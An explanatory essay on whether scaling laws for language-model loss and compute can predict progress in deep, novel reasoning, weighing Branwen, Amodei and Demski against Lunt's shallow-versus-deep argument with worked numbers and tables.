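# Whether scaling compute predicts progress in deep reasoning

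## What is being predicted, and from what

Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved as their developers used more computing power on them. They predict text better and score higher on tests of known facts and methods. Forecasters would like to use that record to predict future abilities. In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* (2025), the writer Taylor Gordon Lunt argues that language models have made a lot of progress in shallow thinking, which applies existing insights, but very little in deep thinking, which produces new ones. He concludes that progress in shallow thinking gives no reason to expect progress in deep thinking.

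Whether he is right depends a lot on what "progress", "deep" and "extrapolate" mean, and people who argue about scaling tend to use all three loosely.

### From training to test scores

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model on a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next.

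The average error in these predictions is called the loss. Researchers compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the right token, and a loss of 6 to about 1 in 400. To test a model on new text, researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains that a model that had merely memorised its training data would look perfect on that data but might fail on anything else.

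Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP to train. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this is roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gives the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase by a factor of about 70 at each step.

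People use models for tasks such as answering exam questions, fixing software or proving theorems. Researchers call these downstream tasks to distinguish them from next-token prediction, which the model was trained to do. A task score counts right answers to particular questions, while the loss averages over every token in a text, most of which have no bearing on any particular task.

Pretraining is also no longer the only use of compute. A model produces each token in a forward pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before that token. If it first writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, it can build on its earlier steps. A commenter under Lunt's earlier post, *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, described this as progress that models "can't make within a single forward pass". Developers make these chains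 more useful with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and a program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The compute that a finished model uses on a problem, for example to write a longer chain, is called inference compute.

When OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose smoothly with both training compute and inference compute. As Forethought points out, the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. "More compute" can mean more pretraining, more RL or a longer chain of thought, and a trend measured for one may not hold for another.

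### The scaling law of 2020

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss, or some other measure, as a function of compute, model size or data. The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Provided that each compute budget went to a model of the right size, the loss L followed a power law in compute C:

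L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The ratio of new compute to old, raised to the power 0.05, has to equal 2, so the ratio is 2 to the power 1/0.05, or 2²⁰. With the fitted constant, a run of 10⁻⁷ petaflop/s-days gives a loss of about 6, and a run of 10⁻¹, a million times as large, gives about 3. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent.

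On a chart with two logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which looks like steady progress. Forethought calls it "poor but predictable scaling". The poor returns matter for predicting dates, because someone has to build the million-fold larger computer, but predicting the loss itself depends only on the line being straight.

The line could not stay straight forever. Natural text contains some randomness that no predictor can remove, so the loss has to level off somewhere above zero, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote at the time. They also noticed that their formula for compute eventually contradicted their formula for data. The two crossed near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, and they expected the laws to break down at or before that point. Halving the loss once more, from 3 to 1.5, would have meant going past it. By the FLOP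 figures above, GPT-3 used some 3,500 petaflop/s-days and GPT-4 more than 200,000, so within a few years developers had reached the range where the laws were expected to break down.

### What replaced it

The 2020 fit is now history. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a different form:

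L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor of natural text would still have. The term in N is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the term in D is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens.

The new fit changed how developers should divide extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of downstream tasks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. It adds that the rule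 is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget; developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

Accounts differ on why the earlier fit was off. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the use of the same training schedule length for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to two other features of the 2020 study: it left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model, and many of its models were small. They generated artificial training curves from the 2022 formula, restricted them to the 2020 range of sizes, counted parameters the 2020 way and fitted the 2020 form without a floor. This gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 0.057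 that Kaplan's group had found before correcting for batch size. In their own small training runs, the counting rule also mattered much more than the schedule. If they are right, the 2020 study fitted a straight line to a short section of a curve.

The floor also changes the worked example. In Pearce and Song's comparison, the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.155 or −0.178, depending on whose fitted constants one uses, so halving that part takes only about 50 to 90 times the compute. But with a floor of 1.7 or 1.8, no amount of compute can halve a total loss already below about 3.5.

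Researchers are still adjusting the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both forms to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted runs with other ratios. On average, the 2020 form explained 50 per cent of the variation and the 2022 form 78 per cent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a hybrid of the two. On one reduced set of runs, the hybrid's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the 2022 form's, but on the full set it was barely lower. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that there is still no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that without one, it is hard to tell when such laws can be trusted.

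### Three meanings of "deep"

"Deep" can refer to serial depth, the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Several people can fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but extra people don't help with a hard puzzle because its blanks depend on each other. This holds even when the hard puzzle takes no more total work than a stack of easy ones that people could share.

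Their formal definition depends on how the circuit needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size and whose depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. The definition applies to a problem in general, so many instances of a serial problem may still have shortcuts. *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues) uses a simpler measure, the number of inference steps a question requires. For example, working out how your mother's brother's daughter is related to you takes two steps.

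Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. A long task can be serially shallow and need no new idea. Sorting a year of receipts for a tax return, for example, can take a day, though hardly any step depends on the one before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, bases a widely used measure on task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's 2025 model o3.

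How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

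Lunt mostly means novelty, the degree to which a problem needs an idea that was not in the training data. One example is the old puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They cannot, because every domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. The argument has two steps and takes a minute once somebody thinks of looking at the colours, but finding that idea may take an evening.

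The question is not novel to a model that has read the puzzle books. Under Lunt's definition, a problem needs no deep thinking if it is simple, if the solver has memorised the answer, or if the solver already has the insight from similar problems. Depth in this sense depends on how the solver reaches the answer, and an observer who does not know the training data cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model had to find the idea.

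Novelty is also distinct from serial depth. A hard Sudoku needs a long chain of reasoning but no invention, while the search for a new idea can be divided among many searchers. Lunt describes human progress as such a shared search. Liu and colleagues exclude from their hypothesis problems so hard that the amount of search accounts for most of the computation, and those are the problems Lunt has in mind.

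### Four claims about the trend

Someone who says that scaling "will continue" may mean only that the loss will keep following the fitted curve beyond the runs used to fit it.

Extrapolating the score on a given task also requires a stable link between the loss and that score. Kaplan and colleagues left open in 2020 whether such a link exists. They compared the loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't show the particular technologies behind it. Emergent abilities are hard to reconcile with a stable link because they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

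Forecasting exam scores perfectly would not help predict progress on hard proofs unless skill at the two rises together. Lunt denies that shallow scores predict deep ones, but this is three separate claims, because "deep" has three meanings. For example, evidence that models which master hour-long tasks go on to master day-long ones bears on task length, but may have little bearing on whether models will find new ideas.

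Predicting when a capability will arrive also requires a forecast of how fast the inputs grow. Lunt guesses that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, fell short of what deep thinking needs by a factor of at least a million (unrelated to the million in the worked example). At his rough forecast of 2.25 times more compute a year, closing that gap would take about 17 years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown fourfold a year, at which a factor of a million takes ten years. The same estimates have better algorithms cutting the compute needed by a further factor of three a year, which would shorten the wait to five and a half years. Lunt would not accept the shorter figures as dates for deep thinking, since he thinks it also needs breakthroughs that arrive at random.

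Other forecasters leave compute out and extrapolate from progress over time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and projected that within five years AI systems could automate many month-long software tasks, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses later data to project when time horizons will reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It gives these dates on the assumption that the fitted trend continues, and cautions that a time horizon is not the time for which a system can work unattended. Such extrapolations do not use the loss. They combine the effects of compute, data, algorithms and money into a single rate, and hold as long as that rate stays the same.

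## The case that the trend carries over to deep reasoning

Most people who expect the trend to carry over accept that reciting a proof is different from finding one. They think a model that keeps improving at prediction will eventually run out of easy things to learn.

### What is left in the loss

Gwern Branwen made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

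Branwen measures loss in bits per character. One bit, or 0.69 nats on the natural-logarithm scale, is the loss from guessing between two equally likely options. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common the letters and spaces are lowers this to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

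After that the gains become tiny. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random wastes one bit here, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, though any human reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive adds even fewer bits per character. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest". People's writing depends on logic, causes and motives, so a model can't predict it ideally without learning these.

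In a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he added a reason for the order in which models learn. Learning facts lowers the loss a lot, while reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next token, so a model memorises an enormous number of facts before it learns to reason. If he is right, we should expect a long stretch of mostly shallow progress before deep progress, and the gap Lunt observed between the two is only weak evidence against the trend carrying over.

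Branwen had doubted all this himself. He thought the rare passages that require reasoning might give too weak a training signal unless developers had far more text than exists, or that a model might go on absorbing facts forever. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss stayed on the curve and it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, without specific training to do so. But he couldn't say what a further fall in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who could. So the hypothesis gives a reason to expect deep reasoning at some point, but no estimate of when.

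His one numerical extrapolation now looks wrong. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute might lower it to 1.24. But the 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 in nats, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. The predicted 1.24 is also well below the floor of about 1.7 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted two years later, though floors differ somewhat between bodies of text.

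The human benchmark in Branwen's argument is also weaker than it looks. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted text that well. But in the experiments described in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, even smart people who had practised for over an hour picked the right next token less often than every model tested except toy ones. Their estimated loss was worse than that of a two-layer toy model. Models may also have passed 0.7 bits per character years ago. Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimates that a token averages 4.5 characters. With that conversion, the loss that the 2022 scaling law gives for Chinchilla is roughly 0.6 bits per character.

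Branwen's argument doesn't need the human comparison. A model's remaining errors raise its loss above the lowest possible value, and those errors include every failure of reasoning that affects how well it predicts the text.

### From high school to the doctorate

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was one of Kaplan's co-authors in 2020, extrapolates from what models can do. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described the hypothesis that AI systems trained by relatively simple algorithms get better at cognitive tasks "across the board" with more compute and data. His group first measured this on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train.

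In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He said models had moved from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, were beginning to do doctoral and professional work, and were further ahead in coding. He gave a 90 per cent chance that within ten years there would be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

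Amodei has held the underlying view since 2017, when he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It says that clever methods matter little and lists seven things that matter more, including compute, the amount and breadth of data, and a training objective that developers can keep scaling. Next-token prediction is one such objective, and RL provides another. He told Patel that Anthropic sees scores rise with the logarithm of RL training on a wide variety of tasks, not just maths contests. Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the word of a company that sells these models.

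Amodei expects RL to generalise beyond the tasks in its training set as developers move from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. His precedent is pretraining, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly to other text. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web.

His remaining doubt, which he calls small, is about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. A discovery like CRISPR is a very clear case of novelty, so he is least confident about the kind of task that makes Lunt's question hardest. He says models already generalise from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, but in the interview he gave no measurements of how far.

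School levels are also an odd scale to extrapolate on. Through college, students mostly show that they have mastered what others know, and only a doctorate requires an original contribution. Extending the trend from college to the doctorate therefore assumes that progress in mastering existing knowledge carries over to making original contributions, which is the point in dispute.

### An odd coincidence, and some higher ceilings

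Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, put dates on this ladder in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He rated the writing of GPT-1 (June 2018) at elementary-school level, GPT-2 (February 2019) at middle school, GPT-3 (June 2020) at high school, GPT-4 (March 2023) at undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) at graduate school. The steps took 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, so it isn't clear what "a similar pace" would mean from here. But Demski argued only that nothing in the ladder suggests a natural limit at human ability, so it would be "an odd coincidence" if progress stopped there.

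Benson-Tilsen replied that the data could explain such a stop. People produced most of it, so a model that learns by imitating them might well stall in the human range. Demski agreed and said the point "invalidates Argument 1, at least as written".

In his second attempt, Demski grants that pretraining can at best reach the level of whatever humans can produce a lot of data for, but he argues that further training raises this limit. In training on human feedback, developers use people's ratings to train a further component to tell better outputs from worse ones, and adjust the model towards the better ones. The limit is then people's ability to recognise a good answer, which often exceeds their ability to write one. RL on tasks with checkable answers raises the limit again, because a program can check a proof or run code that no human could have written. The limit is then what developers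 can test, and they can test performance far above the human level.

This removes the data objection for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, Demski relies on models applying the habits of reasoning they learn from checkable ones, as Amodei also hopes they will.

Demski also asks how far a model could get without any new facts. He uses the "deductive closure" of human knowledge to mean everything that follows from some combination of things people already know. A model that has memorised most of what people have written and can reason in long chains could reach some of these conclusions. The "inductive closure" adds whatever one can infer from patterns in the data. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, and the models could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had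 only attached a label to a concept they already had.

The closure is a high ceiling because it contains every theorem that follows from the accepted axioms, including those that nobody has proved. It also contains the solution to the domino puzzle, since anyone who knows how a chessboard is coloured has all the facts needed. The difficulty is finding the useful combination of facts among a vast number of useless ones. Demski has therefore shown that a lack of new facts need not stop a model, but not how much compute the search takes. He says that the language models of the time could not reach this ceiling. In his experience, they explained textbook category theory flawlessly but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. He had not yet tried this with models trained to reason at length.

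An attendee at a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen raised the more general worry that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but there would surely be others nobody had thought of. Demski replied that capability researchers have "infinite retries". When an attempt fails they can try something else, so they don't have to foresee every obstacle. This seems right, and it is a good reason to expect them to overcome the obstacles eventually. But it doesn't show how long each will take, and Benson-Tilsen believes the missing ideas are of a kind most researchers never have.

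Demski adds that models may not need much creativity of their own. If they take over the programming and other hard work of AI research, researchers will have more time to think up new methods. The insight would come from people, at least at first. This might well lead to deep reasoning, but a forecaster would then have to predict how fast people come up with ideas as well as the effect of compute.

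### From loss per token to length of text

None of these arguments turns a loss into a prediction about long tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) offer a formal way to do this in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Their research group, Epoch AI, calls it the Direct Approach. It is based on how much of a model's text a judge would have to read to be confident that no human wrote it.

Suppose that the judge knows exactly how likely a human and the model are to write any given token. The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of "human" by the ratio

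p(token) / q(token)

where p is the probability that a human would write this token after the preceding text, and q is the probability that the model would. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each token contributes ln p − ln q nats of evidence, which may be positive or negative.

If the text really is human, the average of −ln q is the model's loss L, by the definition of loss. The average of −ln p is the floor E, the loss that remains for a perfect predictor. On average, then, each token adds

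(−ln q) − (−ln p) = L − E

nats of evidence. This is the gap between the model's loss and the floor, also called the reducible loss. (When the model wrote the text, the evidence runs the other way, at about the same rate if the model is already close to human.)

A judge who wants odds of ten to one needs ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The number of tokens required is therefore roughly

T ≈ 2.3 / (L − E)

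At a gap of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs 230 tokens, about a long paragraph, and at 0.001 it needs 2,300, or several pages. These are averages, because the evidence in any single text goes up and down as tokens come in.

To find the compute, one needs a scaling law. Yuxi Liu uses the 2022 law in the form

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

with C in FLOP. For the gap to shrink by a factor of ten, C^0.154 has to grow by a factor of ten, so C has to grow by 10 to the power 1/0.154, which is about 3 million. With the steeper of the two exponents in Pearce and Song's comparison, 0.178, it would be about 400,000. Liu's version gives these figures:

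| Gap above the floor (nats per token) | Text an ideal judge needs (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (GPT-4) | 17 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.01 | 230 | 5 × 10³² |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 1 × 10³⁹ |

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, and Barnett and Besiroglu model this with a slowdown factor. A factor of 50 means that a human needs 50 times as much text. They had no measurement of the factor, so they polled colleagues and took 10 and 290 as the 15th and 85th percentiles. Liu later estimated it at between 5 and 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a bot. A judge who is ten times slower reduces the compute the developer needs by a factor of 3 million, so the range from 10 to 290 alone corresponds to a more than billionfold difference in compute.

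They then assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, and most games are shorter than that, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the approach and found it elegant, says that if it takes several papers to tell a model from a talented scientist, the model can do research as well as the scientist. The converse doesn't hold, because a Go program can play superbly in a style that no human would use. So the method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, and competence may take much less.

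This matters for Yuxi Liu's conclusion that a scaled-up GPT that writes human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. He infers that the first artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI scientist whose papers pass peer review, will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. That is a strong argument against reaching general intelligence by imitation alone, but it has little bearing on RL, which doesn't require a model to write like a person.

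The derivation does support the optimistic case, because it smoothly connects loss to the length over which a model's text stays coherent. As the gap closes, that length grows steadily, with no separate barrier at a page or a book.

Novelty fits less easily, because a decisive idea may take up very few tokens. Suppose that a scientific paper has 10,000 tokens and that a model imitates scientists perfectly except at the one point where the key idea appears. An average gap of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over the whole paper, all of them at that point. The model would have the idea about 22,000 times less often than the scientists do, even though its average loss would be excellent.

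Barnett and Besiroglu can answer that the test should be as long as the work. If an ideal judge needs all 10,000 tokens, the total error is at most about 2.3 nats. Even in this worst case, the model produces the idea a tenth as often as a scientist, and ten attempts might make up the difference. This answer works for an ideal judge but not for a human one. With a slowdown factor of 50, the error could total 115 nats before the judge reached a verdict, which is enough for the model to miss every important idea. The slowdown model also assumes that the judge overlooks all kinds of evidence equally, but a reader who can judge style and can't check the central proof will overlook the evidence that matters most.

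Unsolved problems raise a further difficulty. The loss measures how well a model predicts text that people have written, and nobody has written a solution that the model's attempt could resemble. If the model writes a plausible paper that leaves the problem unsolved, that may be exactly what a typical human author would have written.

### Paying for shallow curves

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the scaling curves are as impressive as their reputation suggests. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under the 2020 law, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. Returns are even worse when scores rise only with the logarithm of compute, as o1's did on the AIME. Ord notes that such returns are typical of brute-force methods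 that try every possibility. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed at every level of performance, but he thinks they have not changed the shape of the curve.

The Direct Approach has the same weakness. Doubling the length of text that fools a judge takes about 90 times the compute, slightly more than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The reply, much of which Ord gives himself, is that spending has grown exponentially, and a small power of an exponentially growing quantity still grows exponentially, only more slowly. If compute grows fourfold a year, the length that fools a judge grows by about 24 per cent a year and doubles in a little over three years. The time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured doubled about every seven months, so something other than this curve must have been driving them. Developers started with budgets so small that they could multiply them thousands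 of times and still afford the next model. The value of a model may also rise much faster than its accuracy, in which case each generation can pay for the next. Ord allows that this might continue until AI systems can improve themselves.

How long compute can keep scaling depends on revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, and that he expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. Data centres take one or two years to build, so he has to order them before he knows whether the growth will continue. He said that if he bought compute assuming revenue would keep growing tenfold a year and was off by just one year, Anthropic would go bankrupt (Fortune, 2026).

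Demski doesn't think the growth in spending can continue beyond 2030 without something quite extreme happening, and it may falter after 2028. His short forecast depends on that growth. If superintelligence, by which he means AI that can do almost anything better than people, hasn't arrived by then, he expects the chance of it arriving in any given year to fall sharply.

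## The case that shallow progress says little about depth

Branwen, Amodei and Demski hope that skill at prediction, or at tasks with checkable answers, will turn into skill at finding new ideas. Lunt thinks finding an idea is a different kind of work from using one and takes vastly more resources. In his view, language models have become better only at using ideas.

### Lunt's argument

Lunt points out that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, too many for any player to go through. Almost all moves are obviously bad, and excluding them leaves only about 10⁴⁰ games. A player who has learned to spot a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, can ignore many more. Lunt calls patterns like this "critical insights". Each one rules out a large part of the search space, and together they may leave a space small enough to search.

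Once one person has an insight, everyone else can use it. According to Lunt, nobody was playing the Berlin Defence, a chess opening, until an opponent used it against Garry Kasparov in the 2000 world championship, and after that everyone played it.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt first described deep thinking in psychological terms, as the unconscious mind making new and useful connections. He described shallow thinking as recall plus simple step-by-step processing, so arithmetic is shallow however long the sum. His follow-up ties the distinction to effort, arguing that new insights are hard to find but easy to use. Both versions define depth by novelty rather than the number of steps, so the argument doesn't directly concern serial depth or long tasks made up of routine parts.

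Lunt's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human strategies. It reached a superhuman level by playing millions of games against itself over three days, which cost millions of dollars. Lunt estimates that the finished program needs 10 to 100 billion times less compute to play one game than training required. In this example, the training algorithm did the deep thinking and the finished program does the shallow thinking.

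He argues that a language model is like the finished program. Its parameters store plenty of insights, but most of these come from human text, and the parameters don't change while the model works on a problem. To find insights on demand, an AI would have to do something like AlphaGo Zero's training while it runs, which would take a new architecture and far more compute. It would also be slow wherever the AI can't simulate the problem. A computer can play a million games of Go in days, but it has no similarly fast way to test ideas about the human body or the economy.

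Finding the new architecture is itself a hard problem with a huge search space. Lunt therefore expects the key ideas for it to arrive "essentially at random", and thinks we can't predict when from the steady record of shallow progress.

### What complexity theory adds

Lunt gives the first step a mathematical basis. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, quickly becomes impractical as n grows. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Lunt says that most problems we want to solve, like curing cancer or designing better AI, can't be solved in polynomial time. His evidence is that finding a solution seems much harder than recognising one. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that without this gap everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be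 Mozart.

In his footnotes, Lunt acknowledges that he simplifies by assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. He also treats every problem outside polynomial time as if it required exponential time, though he says this is probably not true.

A larger difficulty is that results about exponential time usually concern the worst case. As inputs grow, the hardest ones take exponentially many steps, but typical inputs may be easy. Curing a particular cancer is also a single task, with no input size that can grow. The size of a search space is an even weaker guide to difficulty. There are 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, ways to arrange a hundred names, far more than there are chess games, but a computer can put the names in alphabetical order with fewer than a thousand comparisons.

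Composers like Mozart could be rare even if composing didn't take exponential time. If composing a symphony took a million times as much work as appreciating one, very few listeners would be composers.

The weaker claim, that finding an insight takes much more work than using it, still holds. It is easy to believe after an evening spent on the domino puzzle. But without the complexity theory, the claim sets no minimum on the work required, and the ratio of finding work to using work on the problems people care about is what matters.

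### The price of an insight

AlphaGo Zero is Lunt's best evidence that the factor is enormous, but the size of the factor depends on how the finished program plays. If training consisted of millions of games, and the finished program plays as it did in training, then training should take millions of times as much compute as one game, not tens of billions. The larger ratio makes more sense if the finished program picks its moves without the search through possible continuations that it ran in training.

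The training also produced a whole game's worth of insights from nothing, whereas a researcher who wants one new idea starts from everything that others have found. Lunt thinks great researchers make more breakthroughs because they have absorbed more existing insights and spend more time thinking. A language model has read more than any researcher, and more inference compute gives it more time to think, so his account implies that scaling should raise the rate of insights.

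His best answer is that models can't build on what they discover while they work. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives evidence for this. AI systems repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and showed little sign of learning from experience. Developers could presumably train a model on the game, but the learning would still happen in training, as Lunt says.

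Lunt calls his millionfold gap a "very rough guess" and doesn't derive it from the AlphaGo Zero ratio. The time to close the gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At fivefold yearly growth, closing a millionfold gap takes 13.8 / 1.61, or under 9 years, instead of the 17 at Lunt's rate.

| Gap in compute | Years at 2.25 times a year | Years at 5 times a year |
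|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 million | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 billion | 28.4 | 14.3 |

Lunt predicts that the millionfold increase won't happen within ten years. That prediction will be right only if compute grows less than about fourfold a year, which is roughly its recent rate.

In the comments under *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, he accepted that language models could think deeply in principle, writing that "basically any architecture is technically sufficient if you scale it up enough". He thinks an enormous ChatGPT with vast amounts of training data and gigabytes of its own notes would eventually become superintelligent. But he thinks the necessary scale is out of reach, because he sees basically no progress on deep thinking so far. He and the optimists therefore disagree about how much scale is needed, which nobody has measured.

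### How one would know

Deep reasoning is hard to measure because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had to find the insight itself. Somebody may have posted a solution to a similar problem on an obscure website twenty years ago, and the model may have seen it in training. A critic can use this possibility to explain away almost any success.

The optimists have a similar problem. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls. A flattening loss curve would refute the weak hypothesis, but they argue that nothing could refute the strong one unless its supporters say which abilities will emerge and when. By the same standard, Lunt needs to say in advance which achievements would count as deep.

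One test Lunt proposed would use randomly generated two-player games with too many states for any player to list, but enough structure to learn. Knowing chess or Go would not help. The model would have to decide whether the first player can force a win within a given number of moves. Lunt saw no point in running the test because he thought language models would obviously fail, but he later tried a pilot experiment with board games, which he describes in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*.

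People might do badly at such games too. The test removes all existing knowledge, but human researchers nearly always have some to build on. A model could fail the test and still find new ideas in fields it knows well.

Lunt has since introduced a benchmark called LaughBench. He thinks novel jokes that make people laugh are a robust sign of general intelligence and coding tasks are not. This is close to his position in 2025, when he already counted clever jokes as products of deep thinking.

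### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, thinks chain of thought is probably enough, given sufficient training to use it well. If it isn't, he expects companies to realise that this is the bottleneck and invest heavily in removing it, all within about a decade. Several groups are working on recurrent models, which carry an internal state from one step to the next instead of relying on written words.

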